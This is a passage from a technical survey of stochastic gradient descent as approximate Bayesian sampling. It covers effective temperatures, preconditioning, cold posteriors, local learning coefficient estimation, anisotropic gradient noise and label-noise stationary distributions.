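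The diagonal version did worse than a single learning rate on the skin data, even though a single rate is a special case of it. A gap in the proof may explain this. The proof treats a determinant as independent of the preconditioner, which is not true in general, so the diagonal rule need not be the best diagonal choice. The gap doesn't affect the result for the full preconditioner, which substitution confirms directly.

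*Tuning Stochastic Gradient Algorithms for Statistical Inference via Large-Sample Asymptotics* (2022) later proved that, as the dataset grows, the paths of a broad class of stochastic gradient algorithms converge to the linear process that Mandt and colleagues had assumed for their Gaussian approximation.

### Why the match requires full-rank noise

The preconditioner formula contains C⁻¹, which exists only if C has full rank. Mandt and colleagues wrote that if C lacks full rank, Σ does too, which complicates the analysis. From there on they assumed full rank, and they suggested enforcing it by adding very weak isotropic noise to the gradients. Their statement about Σ is correct if the noiseless direction is an eigenvector of the curvature matrix A. Otherwise, the slope along the noiseless direction depends on positions along noisy ones, so noise can spread to it.

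Suppose the noiseless direction v is such an axis. SGD's variance along v is zero, so det Σ is zero and the term −log det Σ makes the KL divergence infinite. SGD ends up on a sheet with no volume, to which a posterior density assigns zero probability. Changing η only rescales the variance along v, which stays zero, so the divergence remains infinite.

The formula for η* does not show this because it uses only the trace of C. If 10 of 1,000 directions have noise variance 1 and the others have none, D/Tr(C) is 100. At η*, the ten noisy directions have 100 times the posterior's temperature, and the rest have a temperature of zero.

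The preconditioner fails even before the noise reaches zero. Along an axis with noise variance c and curvature h, it sets the step size to 2B/(nc). The steps are stable only if the step size times h is below 2, so c must exceed Bh/n. For B = 100, n = 50,000 and h = 1, c must exceed 0.002. At c = 0, no finite step size can produce a positive temperature because there is no noise to rescale.

Very weak artificial noise makes the inverse exist but does not remove this instability. If the noise adds variance q to each batch gradient, the preconditioner's step along v is 2/(nq), which is stable only if q exceeds h/n. If the learning rate is instead fixed at η, the temperature along v is ηq/2, which equals 1/n only if q = 2/(nη). For Fisher scoring, Mandt and colleagues suggest a more practical approach of capping the step size and adding noise in dimensions where the gradient varies too little.

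If the predictions never change along v, exp(−nβL) is constant along it, so only a prior can keep the total probability finite, and the posterior along v equals that prior. Mandt and colleagues put the prior into the loss by giving every example an equal share of it, so its gradient is the same for every example and contributes nothing to C. With a Gaussian prior, SGD therefore converges to the prior's centre along v, while the posterior is as wide as the prior.

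The theorems can fail even when the loss is not completely flat. For f = w²x with noisy labels, the posterior exists without a prior, but A is zero at w = 0, which violates the fourth assumption.

The online tutorial *Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior* simulates a singular case by fitting a mixture of two bell curves, one fixed at zero and the other at b with weight a, to 200 data points. When a = 0, b has no effect, and vice versa. The learning rate follows the rule η = 2B/n. The tutorial reports that the Gaussian theory overestimates SGD's variances by a factor of ten, but its formula omits the learning rate, which is 0.1. Including it gives variances of 0.0004 and 0.0052 along the two main axes, close to the measured 0.0005 and 0.0045.

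The theory predicts that SGD centres on the best-fitting parameters, a = 0.49 and b = 0.14, but SGD's average was a = 0.31 and b = 0.20. This was closer to the posterior's average, a = 0.34 and b = 0.24, than to the theory's prediction. The simulation kept a at 0.01 or above, so SGD could not reach the singular line a = 0.

### Why colder posteriors often predict better

The usual target is β = 1, the ordinary posterior. If the data come from the model and prior, averaging predictions over it is the best strategy in expectation. But neural networks often predict better at β > 1, which researchers call the cold posterior effect.

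Wenzel and colleagues sampled networks using a Langevin method with momentum, at a temperature that is 1/β in the notation used here. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, averaged predictions were clearly better above β = 10 than at β = 1, and were still better at β = 10,000. At β = 1, the average did worse than a single network trained with SGD. A classifier of film reviews did best with β between about 5 and 100.

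They first tested whether inaccurate sampling explained why a β above 1 worked best. On synthetic data drawn from the model and prior, their sampler and a more exact one agreed that β = 1 was best. On CIFAR-10, a β above 1 remained best for every batch size from 32 to 256. They then examined the prior. Networks drawn at random from it put most images into the same few classes, but changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect.

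*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) identified data augmentation, or training on flipped and shifted copies of images, as the key factor. The effect disappeared when augmentation was turned off. The results in *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Ng, van der Heide and colleagues, 2024) largely fit this account. Tuning β instead of leaving it at one raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 88.4 to 92.8 per cent with augmentation, but only from 89.1 to 89.9 per cent without it.

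Augmentation is unlikely to be the only cause. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that colder posteriors also improved agents that learn to play simple video games. Another proposed cause is data curation, which removes examples whose labels people disagree on, but *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that it accounts for only part of the effect. Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, gives the more general condition that a colder posterior helps only if the ordinary one underfits, meaning it fits the training data too loosely. Zhang also shows that a tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior of a different model and prior, so using a β other than one can still be Bayesian.

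Ng and colleagues point to a formula of Watanabe's that explains why singular models might be more sensitive to temperature. For large n, the expected test loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by about

(1/n) [(λ − ν(β))/β + ν(β)],

where λ is the learning coefficient and ν, the singular fluctuation, measures how much the fit varies across the posterior. In a regular, well-specified model both equal D/2, and the expression is D/(2n) at every β. In singular models ν can differ from λ, so temperature can matter, but nobody knows in general how ν depends on β. Good test accuracy is therefore weak evidence that SGD is running at β = 1.

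### The hotter distribution used to estimate the LLC

Estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) usually use a hotter distribution, with β = 1/log n, which is 0.092 for n = 50,000. Watanabe introduced this choice in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) to compute the free energy, −log ∫φ(w) exp(−nL(w)) dw, which statisticians use to compare models. A lower free energy means that the model and prior explain the data better.

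*On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) sets out the reasoning. Put β into the exponent and differentiate with respect to it. The result is the average of nL under the tempered posterior, so the free energy is the integral of this average from β = 0 to β = 1. By the mean value theorem, it must equal the average at some β in between. The volume law for λ shows roughly where. Around a minimum w*, the average of nL is about

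nL(w*) + λ/β.

At β = 1/log n this becomes nL(w*) + λ log n, the two leading terms of the free energy. *Differentiable Causal Discovery for Singular Linear Models under Confounding* (2026) describes the match as exact, but the expression omits a smaller term, (m − 1) log log n, when the multiplicity m exceeds one.

Solving for λ gives the estimator that Lau and colleagues adapted to single points of a network:

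λ̂ = nβ(average of L − L(w*)).

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) restates a theorem by Watanabe that, under technical conditions, this estimator becomes unbiased as n grows if β is proportional to 1/log n. If the model is well specified, the estimator's variance is at most about λβ/2. With β = 1/log n, λ = 100 and a million examples, the standard deviation is at most about 1.9.

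The average in the formula has to come from a distribution with a known temperature. Researchers therefore usually sample with SGLD, whose step is

w ← w − ηĝ + √(2η/(nβ)) z,

where z is a fresh vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The added noise supplies a temperature of 1/(nβ) in every direction, whatever C is. Minibatch noise contributes a further ησ²/(2B) if it is isotropic, and Mandt and colleagues accordingly found that SGLD with a constant learning rate spreads too widely. The excess is small if η is far below 2B/(nβσ²).

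Plain SGD would give the wrong LLC estimate even at a regular minimum. By the covariance equation, its average loss above the minimum is (η/4B) Tr(C), regardless of the curvature, so the estimator would measure the total gradient noise rather than the geometry. That noise can vanish at singular points, which the LLC is meant to describe.

LLC samplers also pull the parameters toward w* to keep them nearby. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, shows that the strength of this pull affects the result if training has not reached a minimum. On a slope with no curvature, the estimator above gives a negative number whose size depends on the pull. Cai studies an alternative, (nβ)² times the variance of the loss, which does not require L(w*). Errors from estimating the loss on minibatches inflate this variance. In networks trained on handwritten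 digits, these errors made up 77.5 per cent of it after 40 passes through the data. The uncorrected measure fell between passes 40 and 100 in all five networks, while the measure corrected for these errors dipped in mid-training and then rose.

### Testing samplers on degenerate models

A sampler with finite steps can miss the right distribution even when its noise has the right temperature. Convergence proofs for SGLD generally assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows with distance, and Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks break this limit. Such a network multiplies its input by M weight matrices in turn, so it can express only linear functions. For M above one, it has degenerate minima, and its squared-error loss is a polynomial of degree 2M, so the gradient grows faster than linearly. Langevin sampling with a fixed step size can then diverge.

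These networks are still useful for testing because a 2024 theorem by Miki Aoyagi gives their exact LLC. Hitchcock and Hoogland generated 100 random problems in each of four size classes, from about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. They lowered the rank of some layers at random to vary the degeneracy. Each sampler started at the true parameters and ran for 50,000 steps on a million examples, with batches of 500 and β = 1/log n. The estimate used only the last 5,000 steps.

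They compared ordinary SGLD with four variants. Two adapt each parameter's step size to its recent gradients, as the optimizers RMSProp and Adam do, and two use momentum. Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but many runs of ordinary SGLD diverged at those step sizes. The two adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, varied less and ranked the networks by LLC more reliably, although their advantage was less clear in the smallest class.

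Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend the RMSProp version, partly because its failures are easy to notice. When the step size is too large, its estimates jump far above D/2, the theoretical maximum, whereas the Adam version gets worse gradually. The RMSProp version was also more stable than ordinary SGLD on part of a small language model, where the true LLC is unknown.

The success of the adaptive samplers has no theoretical explanation yet. Wenzel and colleagues point out that step sizes that depend on the current parameters make Langevin sampling incorrect without an extra term, which practitioners usually leave out because it takes a lot of computation. The benchmark might not reveal the resulting error, because an accurate LLC requires only the right average loss. A sampler could therefore pass while making some directions too hot and others too cold.

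## Why different directions have different temperatures

Minibatch noise is usually stronger in some directions than in others, and the stronger noise makes those directions hotter. Near a quadratic minimum, the covariance equation that Mandt and colleagues used gives each direction's temperature. Take as axes the eigenvectors of the Hessian, which are perpendicular directions with curvatures h₁, h₂ and so on. In these axes, the equation ΣA + AΣ = (η/B)C becomes a separate equation for each entry:

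(hᵢ + hⱼ) Σᵢⱼ = (η/B) Cᵢⱼ.

Setting i = j shows that SGD's variance along axis i is ηCᵢᵢ/(2Bhᵢ). A density proportional to exp(−L/T) has variance T/hᵢ there, so the two variances agree if

Tᵢ = ηCᵢᵢ/(2B).

This is the earlier formula for T, with σ² replaced by the noise variance along that axis.

### An example with two curvatures

If C equals the Hessian, as it does at the true parameter of a well-specified model, the temperature along axis i is ηhᵢ/(2B), which is proportional to the curvature. SGD's variance is then η/(2B) along every axis, steep or flat. The tempered posterior has variance 1/(nβhᵢ) along axis i, so it is wider along flat axes.

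This example uses n = 50,000, η = 0.1 and B = 100, with curvatures of 1 and 0.01. The implied 1/β, which is n times the temperature, measures how hot SGD is relative to the ordinary posterior.

| | Curvature 1 | Curvature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the ordinary posterior | 0.00002 | 0.002 |
| Variance of SGD at η = 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Implied 1/β at η = 0.1 | 25 | 0.25 |
| Variance of SGD at η = 0.00792 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |
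| Implied 1/β at η = 0.00792 | 1.98 | 0.02 |

At η = 0.1, SGD's effective temperature is 25 times too high along the steep axis and four times too low along the flat one. Lowering the learning rate to 0.004 would correct the steep axis but leave the flat one 100 times too cold, while raising it to 0.4 would correct the flat axis but leave the steep one 100 times too hot.

For D = 2 parameters and Tr(C) = 1.01, Mandt and colleagues' η*, the learning rate that minimizes the KL divergence, is 0.00792. At this rate, the two values of 1/β average to one, but neither is close to one. The divergence falls from 10.7 at η = 0.1 to 1.6 at η*, and the flat axis accounts for about nine-tenths of the remaining divergence. Flattening that axis further would lower its temperature, which goes to zero as the curvature does.

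### A potential that differs from the loss

If the temperature depends on direction, no single T makes exp(−L/T) the density of SGD. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference*, looked for a function that could take the place of L. They wrote the stationary density as exp(−Φ/T₀), where T₀ = η/(2B), and called Φ the potential. They then showed that the density of SGD moves steadily toward the minimum of a free energy,

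(average of Φ) − T₀ × (entropy).

Entropy measures how widely a density spreads, so SGD balances a low potential against a wide spread. The free energy used in physics describes this balance. It differs from the free energy used to compare statistical models, which involves the posterior.

The minimization is true almost by construction, because Chaudhari and Soatto define Φ from the density that SGD ends up with. Their result that Φ equals the loss if and only if the noise is isotropic is more informative. For constant noise near a quadratic minimum, the covariance equation gives the same answer, up to a constant factor.

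Φ can have a very different shape from the loss. When C = H, SGD's variance is T₀ in every direction, so Φ is half the squared distance from the minimum, whatever the curvatures are. In the example above, SGD spreads out equally in every direction even though the loss is a long valley.

Chaudhari and Soatto also measured how uneven the noise is. They computed all the eigenvalues of C for small networks, with up to about 27,000 weights, trained on handwritten digits or CIFAR images. Only 0.3 to 2 per cent of the eigenvalues were above the cutoff for counting as nonzero, which was the largest eigenvalue times the number of weights times the computer's numerical precision. If they worked in single precision, the cutoff for the biggest network was about 0.3 per cent of its largest eigenvalue, so some directions they counted as noiseless may have received weak noise.

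Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo note in *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) that the rank of C is at most n − 1, because the deviations of n gradients from their average sum to zero. That limit can't explain the low rank in these measurements, because the networks had fewer weights than there were training images. The low rank also casts doubt on Chaudhari and Soatto's assumption that a stationary density exists, which can fail if some directions receive no noise.

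### Detailed balance and circulating probability

Uneven noise can also keep probability moving in loops. When many training runs have reached a stationary density, detailed balance holds if equally many runs travel each way between any two places. The flow J is then zero everywhere, and a long run looks statistically the same forwards and backwards in time. Without detailed balance, the density can stay constant while runs keep circulating.

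For constant noise near a quadratic minimum, detailed balance holds exactly when C and H have a common set of eigenvectors. It therefore holds when C = H, even though the directions have different temperatures.

For an example of circulation, suppose the loss has curvatures 1 and 3 along two axes, and each random kick moves both coordinates by the same amount. A kick moves SGD away from the minimum along the diagonal. The steeper coordinate returns three times as fast, so the path back bends toward the flatter axis. After a kick in the opposite direction, the path turns in the same rotational direction, so there is a net rotation. The average flow completes one full turn every 2π/√3 ≈ 3.6 units of time, or about 36 steps at η = 0.1. A model with one parameter can't show this effect because motion along a line can't form a loop.

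Chaudhari and Soatto looked for loops in the path that a tiny network's weights took during training on digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. They trained it for 100,000 passes through the data, saved the weights after each pass, and measured the frequencies in the changes between passes. Independent random changes would have equal power at all frequencies. The measured changes had extra power at low frequencies, though without sharp peaks, and the weights stayed correlated over long periods. Chaudhari and Soatto attributed this to circulation, but slow drift along flat directions could produce the same pattern. A more direct test would check whether pairs of weights tend to rotate in one direction.

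They also present a two-dimensional example in which the path circles a saddle point, where the gradient is zero and the loss curves up in one direction and down in another. They built it by adding a rotating force to isotropic noise. The resulting drift is not the gradient of any loss, so the example does not show that SGD would behave this way.

*The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) derives circulation for linear regression in the joint space of the weights and their velocities, where probability currents make the two oscillate together. It also reports that a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on ImageNet matched several of the theory's predictions.

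### How closely the noise follows the curvature

The temperatures in a real network depend on how closely C follows H. *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) argued that the two are approximately equal late in training if the parameters are near the true ones. That condition is doubtful for trained networks, but researchers still treat noise as proportional to curvature. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026), which compares SGD with a variant that uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, proves this proportionality up to constant factors for the model it studies.

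Measurements broadly support proportionality between C and H but differ on how exact it is. *Adaptive Inertia* (2020) compared the entries of C and H in the axes of the Hessian, for Hessian entries between 0.0001 and 0.5. C was approximately proportional to H even far from a minimum, and the correlation was especially high in flat directions. Zhang and colleagues fitted a power law to the steepest directions within single layers, with noise variance proportional to hᵅ. Across networks, the average α ranged from 0.96 to 1.12 for squared error and from 1.08 to 1.51 for cross-entropy.

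An α of 1.1 is compatible with the earlier result. Over the range that *Adaptive Inertia* examined, it would change the ratio of noise to curvature by a factor of only about 2.3, which would be hard to see among scattered points. An α of 1.5 would change the ratio by a factor of about 70, so α may differ between networks. It also differs between layers of the same network. In a digit classifier with four hidden layers, α was smaller in layers closer to the output. When Zhang and colleagues combined several layers, a single power law no longer fitted well.

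The temperature is also proportional to h^α, so α determines how much it differs between directions. With α = 1, a direction of curvature 1 is 100 times as hot as one of curvature 0.01. With α = 1.5, it is 1,000 times as hot. SGD's variance is proportional to h^(α−1), so at α = 1.5 the flatter direction has a tenth of the steeper direction's variance under SGD, but 100 times its variance under the posterior.

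Zhang and colleagues explain the faster growth by comparing curvature for single examples. H is the average of these curvatures, whereas under their approximations C depends on the average of their squares, which gives sharply curved examples more weight, so the two averages need not grow at the same rate. If all the single-example curvatures are nonnegative, α must lie between one and two. With cross-entropy, the curvature of sharply curved examples also tended to align with the steep directions of the whole loss, which raised α. With squared error, the strength of an example's curvature was nearly independent of its alignment. Replacing each example's largest curvature with the average lowered α toward one for cross-entropy but hardly changed the squared-error results.

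The same experiments provide some evidence about circulation. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the noise along different Hessian axes averaged about 0.07, compared with about 0.2 when Zhang and colleagues rotated C at random. C and H therefore have similar but not identical eigenvectors. A second measure gives more weight to pairs of directions with very different curvatures, which circulate most readily for a given correlation. On that measure, C sometimes aligned with H no better than the rotated matrix did. Detailed balance is thus at best an approximation for these networks.

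Findings also differ on whether the size of the noise changes during training. Chaudhari and Soatto found almost the same eigenvalues after 20, 40 and 100 per cent of training, and concluded that C is nearly constant. *The alignment property of SGD noise* (2022) reports that for many models the size of the noise is proportional to the loss, so it should shrink as the loss falls. The eigenvalues in Chaudhari and Soatto's plots cover such a wide range that a moderate overall change would be hard to see.

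### Flatter directions can vary less

Feng and Tu (2020), in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, found that SGD wandered less in flatter directions, the opposite of what a single temperature would produce. They trained a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 50 units each and followed the 2,500 weights between those layers for ten passes through the data. They then used principal component analysis to find the perpendicular directions in which these weights varied most. Along each direction, they measured the width of the interval in which the loss stayed below e (about 2.7) times its minimum.

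For several learning rates and batch sizes, the variance fell roughly as the fourth power of this width, so a direction twice as wide had about a sixteenth of the variance. Curvature falls as the square of the width, so a single temperature would have made the variance grow as the square and given the wider direction four times as much.

Even C = H does not produce this result, because it makes the variance equal in every direction. Feng and Tu's explanation depends on relaxation time as well as noise. SGD relaxes so slowly in flat directions that ten passes may not be enough to reach the stationary variance. Over a short period, the variance depends on the noise alone rather than on the noise divided by the curvature, and the noise is weaker in flat directions. Their theory predicts that the variance falls as the inverse square of the width, which they acknowledge is weaker than the measured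 fall. By the same reasoning, Zhang and colleagues' α of 1.14 for a network of nearly the same design would imply a power of about 2.3 instead of 2.

Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, attribute part of the gap to the choice of axes. Principal component analysis picks out directions that happened to vary a lot in a finite recording. When they simulated SGD in 2,500 dimensions with equal curvature and equal noise in every direction, the principal components still appeared to have very different variances. For the first layer of a real image classifier, the variance grew as curvature to the power 1.54 along principal components but only 1.02 along Hessian eigenvectors. Equivalently, the variance scaled as width to the power of about −3.1 along principal components and −2.0 along Hessian eigenvectors.

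Much of the remaining effect comes from the order in which SGD draws its examples. Most training code uses every example once per pass. If the weights hardly move during a pass, the errors of its batches must add up to zero, so later errors cancel earlier ones. In steep directions this makes little difference, because SGD returns to the minimum before the cancellation happens. In flat directions it remembers errors for longer than a pass, and the cancellation keeps its variance small. For momentum m, the change occurs near a curvature of

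3B(1 − m)/(ηn).

Kühn and Rosenow tested this on a small convolutional network with about 137,000 parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. They tracked the weights along the 5,000 Hessian eigenvectors with the largest curvature, over 20 passes through the training data. Above the predicted crossover, at a curvature of about 0.43, the variance of the weights was roughly constant, as expected if C is proportional to H. Below it, the variance grew as curvature to the power 1.08, close to the predicted power of one. The fluctuations of the loss along these eigenvectors were 62 per cent smaller than equal variances would imply. The weights were still drifting steadily, so the network had not fully reached a stationary density, and Kühn and Rosenow subtracted the drift before computing variances.

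When they drew every batch from the whole dataset instead, the cancellation disappeared and the variance stayed constant over a wider range of curvatures. It still fell in the flattest directions, which they attributed to the limited length of the recording. The inverse relation between variance and flatness therefore comes partly from the sampling order and the measurement, and does not by itself require α to be far above one.

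Variances can differ even if noise does not follow curvature exactly. *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) finds that even a single linear layer has unequal variances unless it is trained on far more data than necessary.

In the two-curvature example, the flat axis lies below the crossover, which is at 0.06 without momentum. Drawing each example once per pass therefore lowers that axis's implied 1/β from 0.25 to about 0.04, while the steep axis stays near 25. Sampling with replacement would restore the 0.25, but the steep axis would still be 100 times as hot as the flat one. Equalizing the two temperatures requires a different step size for each direction. Mandt and colleagues' full preconditioner does this, and Adam does it in part.

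## Noise that disappears at a perfect fit and noise that remains

Adjusting the step size in each direction can equalize temperatures only while every direction has some gradient noise. A regression network that fits every training example exactly has no residuals and therefore no gradient noise, whatever η and B are. If some residuals remain at the best parameters, because the labels are noisy or the network is too small, SGD usually keeps moving the parameters.

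### One weight with two sources of noise

Let x be the distance of a single weight from its best value, with loss L = ½ax². Suppose the gradients of single examples have variance σ² + sx². The σ² comes from label errors, which are still there at the best weight. The sx² comes from the weight's own error, which affects some examples more than others and disappears at x = 0. The continuous-time equation is

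dx = −ax dt + √(τ(σ² + sx²)) dW.

A density is again stationary if the flow J is zero everywhere. The noise now depends on x, so it has to stay inside the derivative:

J = −axp − (τ/2) d/dx[(σ² + sx²)p].

Write q for (σ² + sx²)p. Setting J = 0 gives

d(log q)/dx = −2ax / (τ(σ² + sx²)),

and integrating this gives q ∝ (σ² + sx²)^(−a/(τs)). Dividing by σ² + sx² recovers the density:

p(x) ∝ (σ² + sx²)^(−1 − a/(τs)).

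The −1 in the exponent raises the density where noise is weak, because runs leave quiet places more slowly than noisy ones.

If τ is small, the exponent is large and negative, and the density is close to exp(−ax²/(τσ²)). This is exp(−L/T) with T = τσ²/2, the temperature for constant noise. At larger τ, the tails of the density are much heavier than a Gaussian's. The slope of log p against the loss gives a temperature at each level of the loss,

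(τ/2)(σ² + 2sL/a) / (1 + τs/a),

which rises as the loss does. This hardly matters close to the minimum. With a = 1 and s = 2, the value of s for Gaussian inputs, sx² averages 11 per cent of σ² at τ = 0.1 and 0.1 per cent at τ = 0.001.

The variance of x is τσ²/(2a − τs) when τs is below 2a. The table gives the standard deviation for a = 1 and s = 2.

| τ | σ² = 1 | σ² = 0.01 | σ² = 0.0001 | σ² = 0 |
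|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.0022 | 0.00022 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.0071 | 0.00071 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.024 | 0.0024 | 0 |

Reducing σ narrows the density in proportion without changing its shape. In the last column, where σ = 0, the density is a single point at every τ, as for f = wx with exact labels. A typical run then approaches x = 0 exponentially at the rate a + τs/2, so the noise speeds up convergence. If τs exceeds 2a, the average of x² still grows over time, because rare runs move very far from x = 0.

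Whether the posterior variance shrinks along with SGD's as σ falls depends on the likelihood. If the likelihood gives the labels variance one, the posterior variance is 1/(na) whatever the true label noise, so SGD becomes too cold as σ falls. If the likelihood uses the true label variance σ², the posterior variance is σ²/(na), and for small τ, SGD's variance is nτ/2 times that at every σ. This constant ratio holds only for a model with one best weight. In a large network, many parameter settings may fit the data perfectly, and the posterior then spreads over all of them while SGD stops at one.

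### When noise scales with the loss

Wojtowytsch (2021), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Noise of Machine Learning Type. Part I*, proved that vanishing noise lets SGD converge without lowering its learning rate η. The main conditions are that the variance of the noise is at most a constant times the loss, the squared gradient is at least a constant times the loss, and the curvature has an upper limit. If η is below a threshold set by these constants, the expected loss falls exponentially to zero. Under noise of constant strength, the corresponding guarantee is only that the loss falls to a floor proportional to η.

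For the one-weight model with σ = 0, the theorem gives the exact answer. Each step multiplies the average loss by

(1 − ηa)² + η²s/B.

With a = 1, s = 2, η = 0.1 and B = 100, this factor is 0.8102, so 100 steps reduce the average loss by a factor of more than a billion. If σ² is 1 instead of 0, the same run levels off at an average excess loss of about 0.00026.

The condition on the noise is mild, since it holds for squared error if the derivatives of the predictions are bounded. But the condition on the gradient excludes every local minimum and saddle point where the loss is positive, which Wojtowytsch acknowledges is unrealistic for deep learning. A second theorem allows such points at intermediate losses and still guarantees convergence with probability one. Its proof relies on SGD eventually jumping into the low-loss region by chance, which may take far longer than any real training run.

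Cross-entropy behaves differently because it never reaches zero at finite weights. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 1 − ε, its loss on that example is about ε, but the squared gradient with respect to its scores is of order ε². The gradient condition therefore fails at low loss, and the theorem does not apply. As the classifier grows more confident, its gradient noise shrinks but never disappears.

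In *Convergence of continuous-time stochastic gradient descent*, Lugosi and Nualart (2024) point out that a run of the continuous-time equation can converge to a minimum only if the noise vanishes there. Once a run reaches zero loss, it stays at that point. They also prove that a run converges with positive probability if it starts close enough to a perfect fit and η is small enough. For deep linear networks with exact labels, suitable starting weights and a small η make this probability as close to one as desired. They could not verify their conditions for nonlinear networks.

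A high enough noise level might prevent the collapse. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Noise of Machine Learning Type. Part II*, Wojtowytsch (2021) examines a simplified case in which the noise has variance κL in every direction. The zero-flow calculation now gives

p(w) ∝ L(w)^(−1 − 2/(τκ)).

(The constants in the original differ by a factor of two, because its equation for the density omits the usual ½.) This density is infinite wherever the loss is zero, so it makes sense only if its total probability is finite. Let c be the number of independent directions in which the loss rises from the set of perfect fits, and let r be the distance from that set. The loss grows as r², so the density grows as r^(−2 − 4/(τκ)) close to the set, while the volume available at distance r is proportional to r^(c−1). The total is finite near the set only if

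τκ > 4/(c − 2).

With one or two such directions, no noise level satisfies this condition, and any stationary distribution lies entirely on the set of perfect fits. With three, τκ must exceed 4, and with 102, only 0.04. The threshold falls because a random kick is more likely to miss the set when more directions lead away from it.

For squared error, a rough estimate turns this into a familiar condition. If all examples have derivatives of similar length, the total noise variance near a perfect fit is about 2L times the sum of the curvatures. Spreading it equally over c directions gives κ, and for large c the threshold becomes

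τ × (sum of curvatures) ≈ 2.

An overparameterized network, which has enough parameters to fit every example, could therefore settle at a perfect fit when the learning rate is low but keep fluctuating when it is high.

In the second regime, the stationary density has finite total probability far from the minimum only if the loss grows faster than quadratically, so a purely quadratic loss has no such density at any noise level. Even where the density exists, every distribution on the set of perfect fits is also stationary, and Wojtowytsch leaves open which stationary distribution a typical run approaches.

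As the noise falls toward the threshold, the density concentrates on the flatter parts of the set. In this limit, it weights a point by one over the square root of the product of the point's nonzero curvatures, which is the same weighting that weak isotropic noise gives. Wojtowytsch concludes that the two favour different kinds of flatness, but the example behind this conclusion uses an exponent of ½ where the theorem requires 1. The difference disappears with the correct exponent.

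If the lowest achievable loss is some L₀ above zero, the noise cannot vanish in this model. The same formula then describes an ordinary stationary density, which is unique under mild conditions on how the loss grows. For small τ, it is close to exp(−(L − L₀)/T) near the minimum, with

T = τκL₀/2.

The effective temperature is proportional to the irreducible loss L₀, which the user does not choose. Halving L₀ lowers the temperature as much as halving the learning rate does.

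### What label noise does in deep linear networks

Noise in a real network varies with direction, and its strength depends on more than the loss. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) derive the noise for deep linear networks with M weight matrices. The labels come from a fixed target matrix, sometimes with random errors of variance σ². The network learns the target as a set of modes, each linking one input direction to one output direction. The network's strength on a mode is q, and the target's is q*.

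Two assumptions separate the modes. The layers must stay balanced, so that each contributes equally to q, and the network must not mix the target's modes. The variance that SGD adds to q per unit of time is then

D(q) = τM²(2(q* − q)² + σ²) q^(4 − 4/M).

For M = 1, this is the noise in the one-weight model with s = 2. With more layers, the last factor makes the noise small when the mode is weak, because changing one layer has little effect while the other layers are close to zero. Without label errors, D also falls to zero when the mode reaches its target. D peaks in between, at half the target strength for two layers and three-fifths for four. Corlouer and colleagues use this peak to predict when the network will finish learning a mode.

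The stationary distributions follow the same pattern as for one weight. Without label errors, all the probability ends up at q = q*. With them, q has a nearly Gaussian distribution around its target, with variance

(τσ²/2) M q*^(2 − 2/M).

Corlouer and colleagues call this distribution approximately Boltzmann, meaning it has the form exp(−L/T). This holds for each mode separately but not for all of them together, because their temperatures differ. The loss from one mode is ½(q − q*)², so the variance above is also the mode's temperature, which depends on q*. In a four-layer network with target strengths of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4, the strongest mode's temperature is about four times the weakest's. The curvature along a mode is Mq*^(2 − 2/M), so these temperatures are proportional to curvature, as they are whenever C is proportional to H.

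Corlouer and colleagues simulated networks with 12 × 12 weight matrices and a target with those three strengths, usually with a learning rate of 0.005 and a batch size of one. Without label errors, the final values of the strongest mode formed a sharp peak at its target of 1.0. Label errors with variance 0.1 widened the peak into a roughly Gaussian distribution. For two layers at these settings, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.022.

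Each step used newly drawn data, but the gradient noise still vanished because the labels were exact and the network could represent the target. Training on fresh data is therefore not enough to keep SGD moving.

The continuous-time equation matched SGD less well. When they simulated it without label errors, the final distribution was wider than SGD's, though narrower than with isotropic noise. They attributed the difference to the simulation's finite time steps, since smaller steps reduced it. In another comparison, SGD took about 200 units of time to learn all three modes, while the simulated equation took about 30. The theory thus predicts the final state of each mode more accurately than the time taken to reach it.

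Corlouer and colleagues also suspect that the distribution with label errors eventually collapses to a point. Their equation for one mode does not predict this, because the label errors keep D positive at q = q*. A collapse would require something the equation leaves out, such as a drift along a valley of equally good weights, or something it makes very unlikely, such as a return to q = 0, where the noise vanishes despite the label errors.

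### Estimating temperature from loss and entropy

Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, compared the two cases in image classifiers. They estimated the temperature from training runs instead of assuming a formula for it. They used the free energy from physics, U − TS, with the average training loss as U and the entropy of the weights as S. For each learning rate, they asked whether there is a temperature T at which SGD's long-run behaviour at that rate gives the lowest U − TS of all the rates they tried. This T is the slope dU/dS, the change in loss per unit of entropy as the learning rate varies.

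They trained a small convolutional network and ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 image datasets, using one version of each network that was too narrow to fit the training set and one that was wide enough. They used 28 learning rates and a batch size of 128, and ran the convolutional networks for 1.6 million steps. They built the networks so that only the direction of the weight vector affected the output, and rescaled this vector to length one after every step to keep the effective step size fixed. They estimated entropy from the distances between neighbouring points in windows of 1,000 points along each run.

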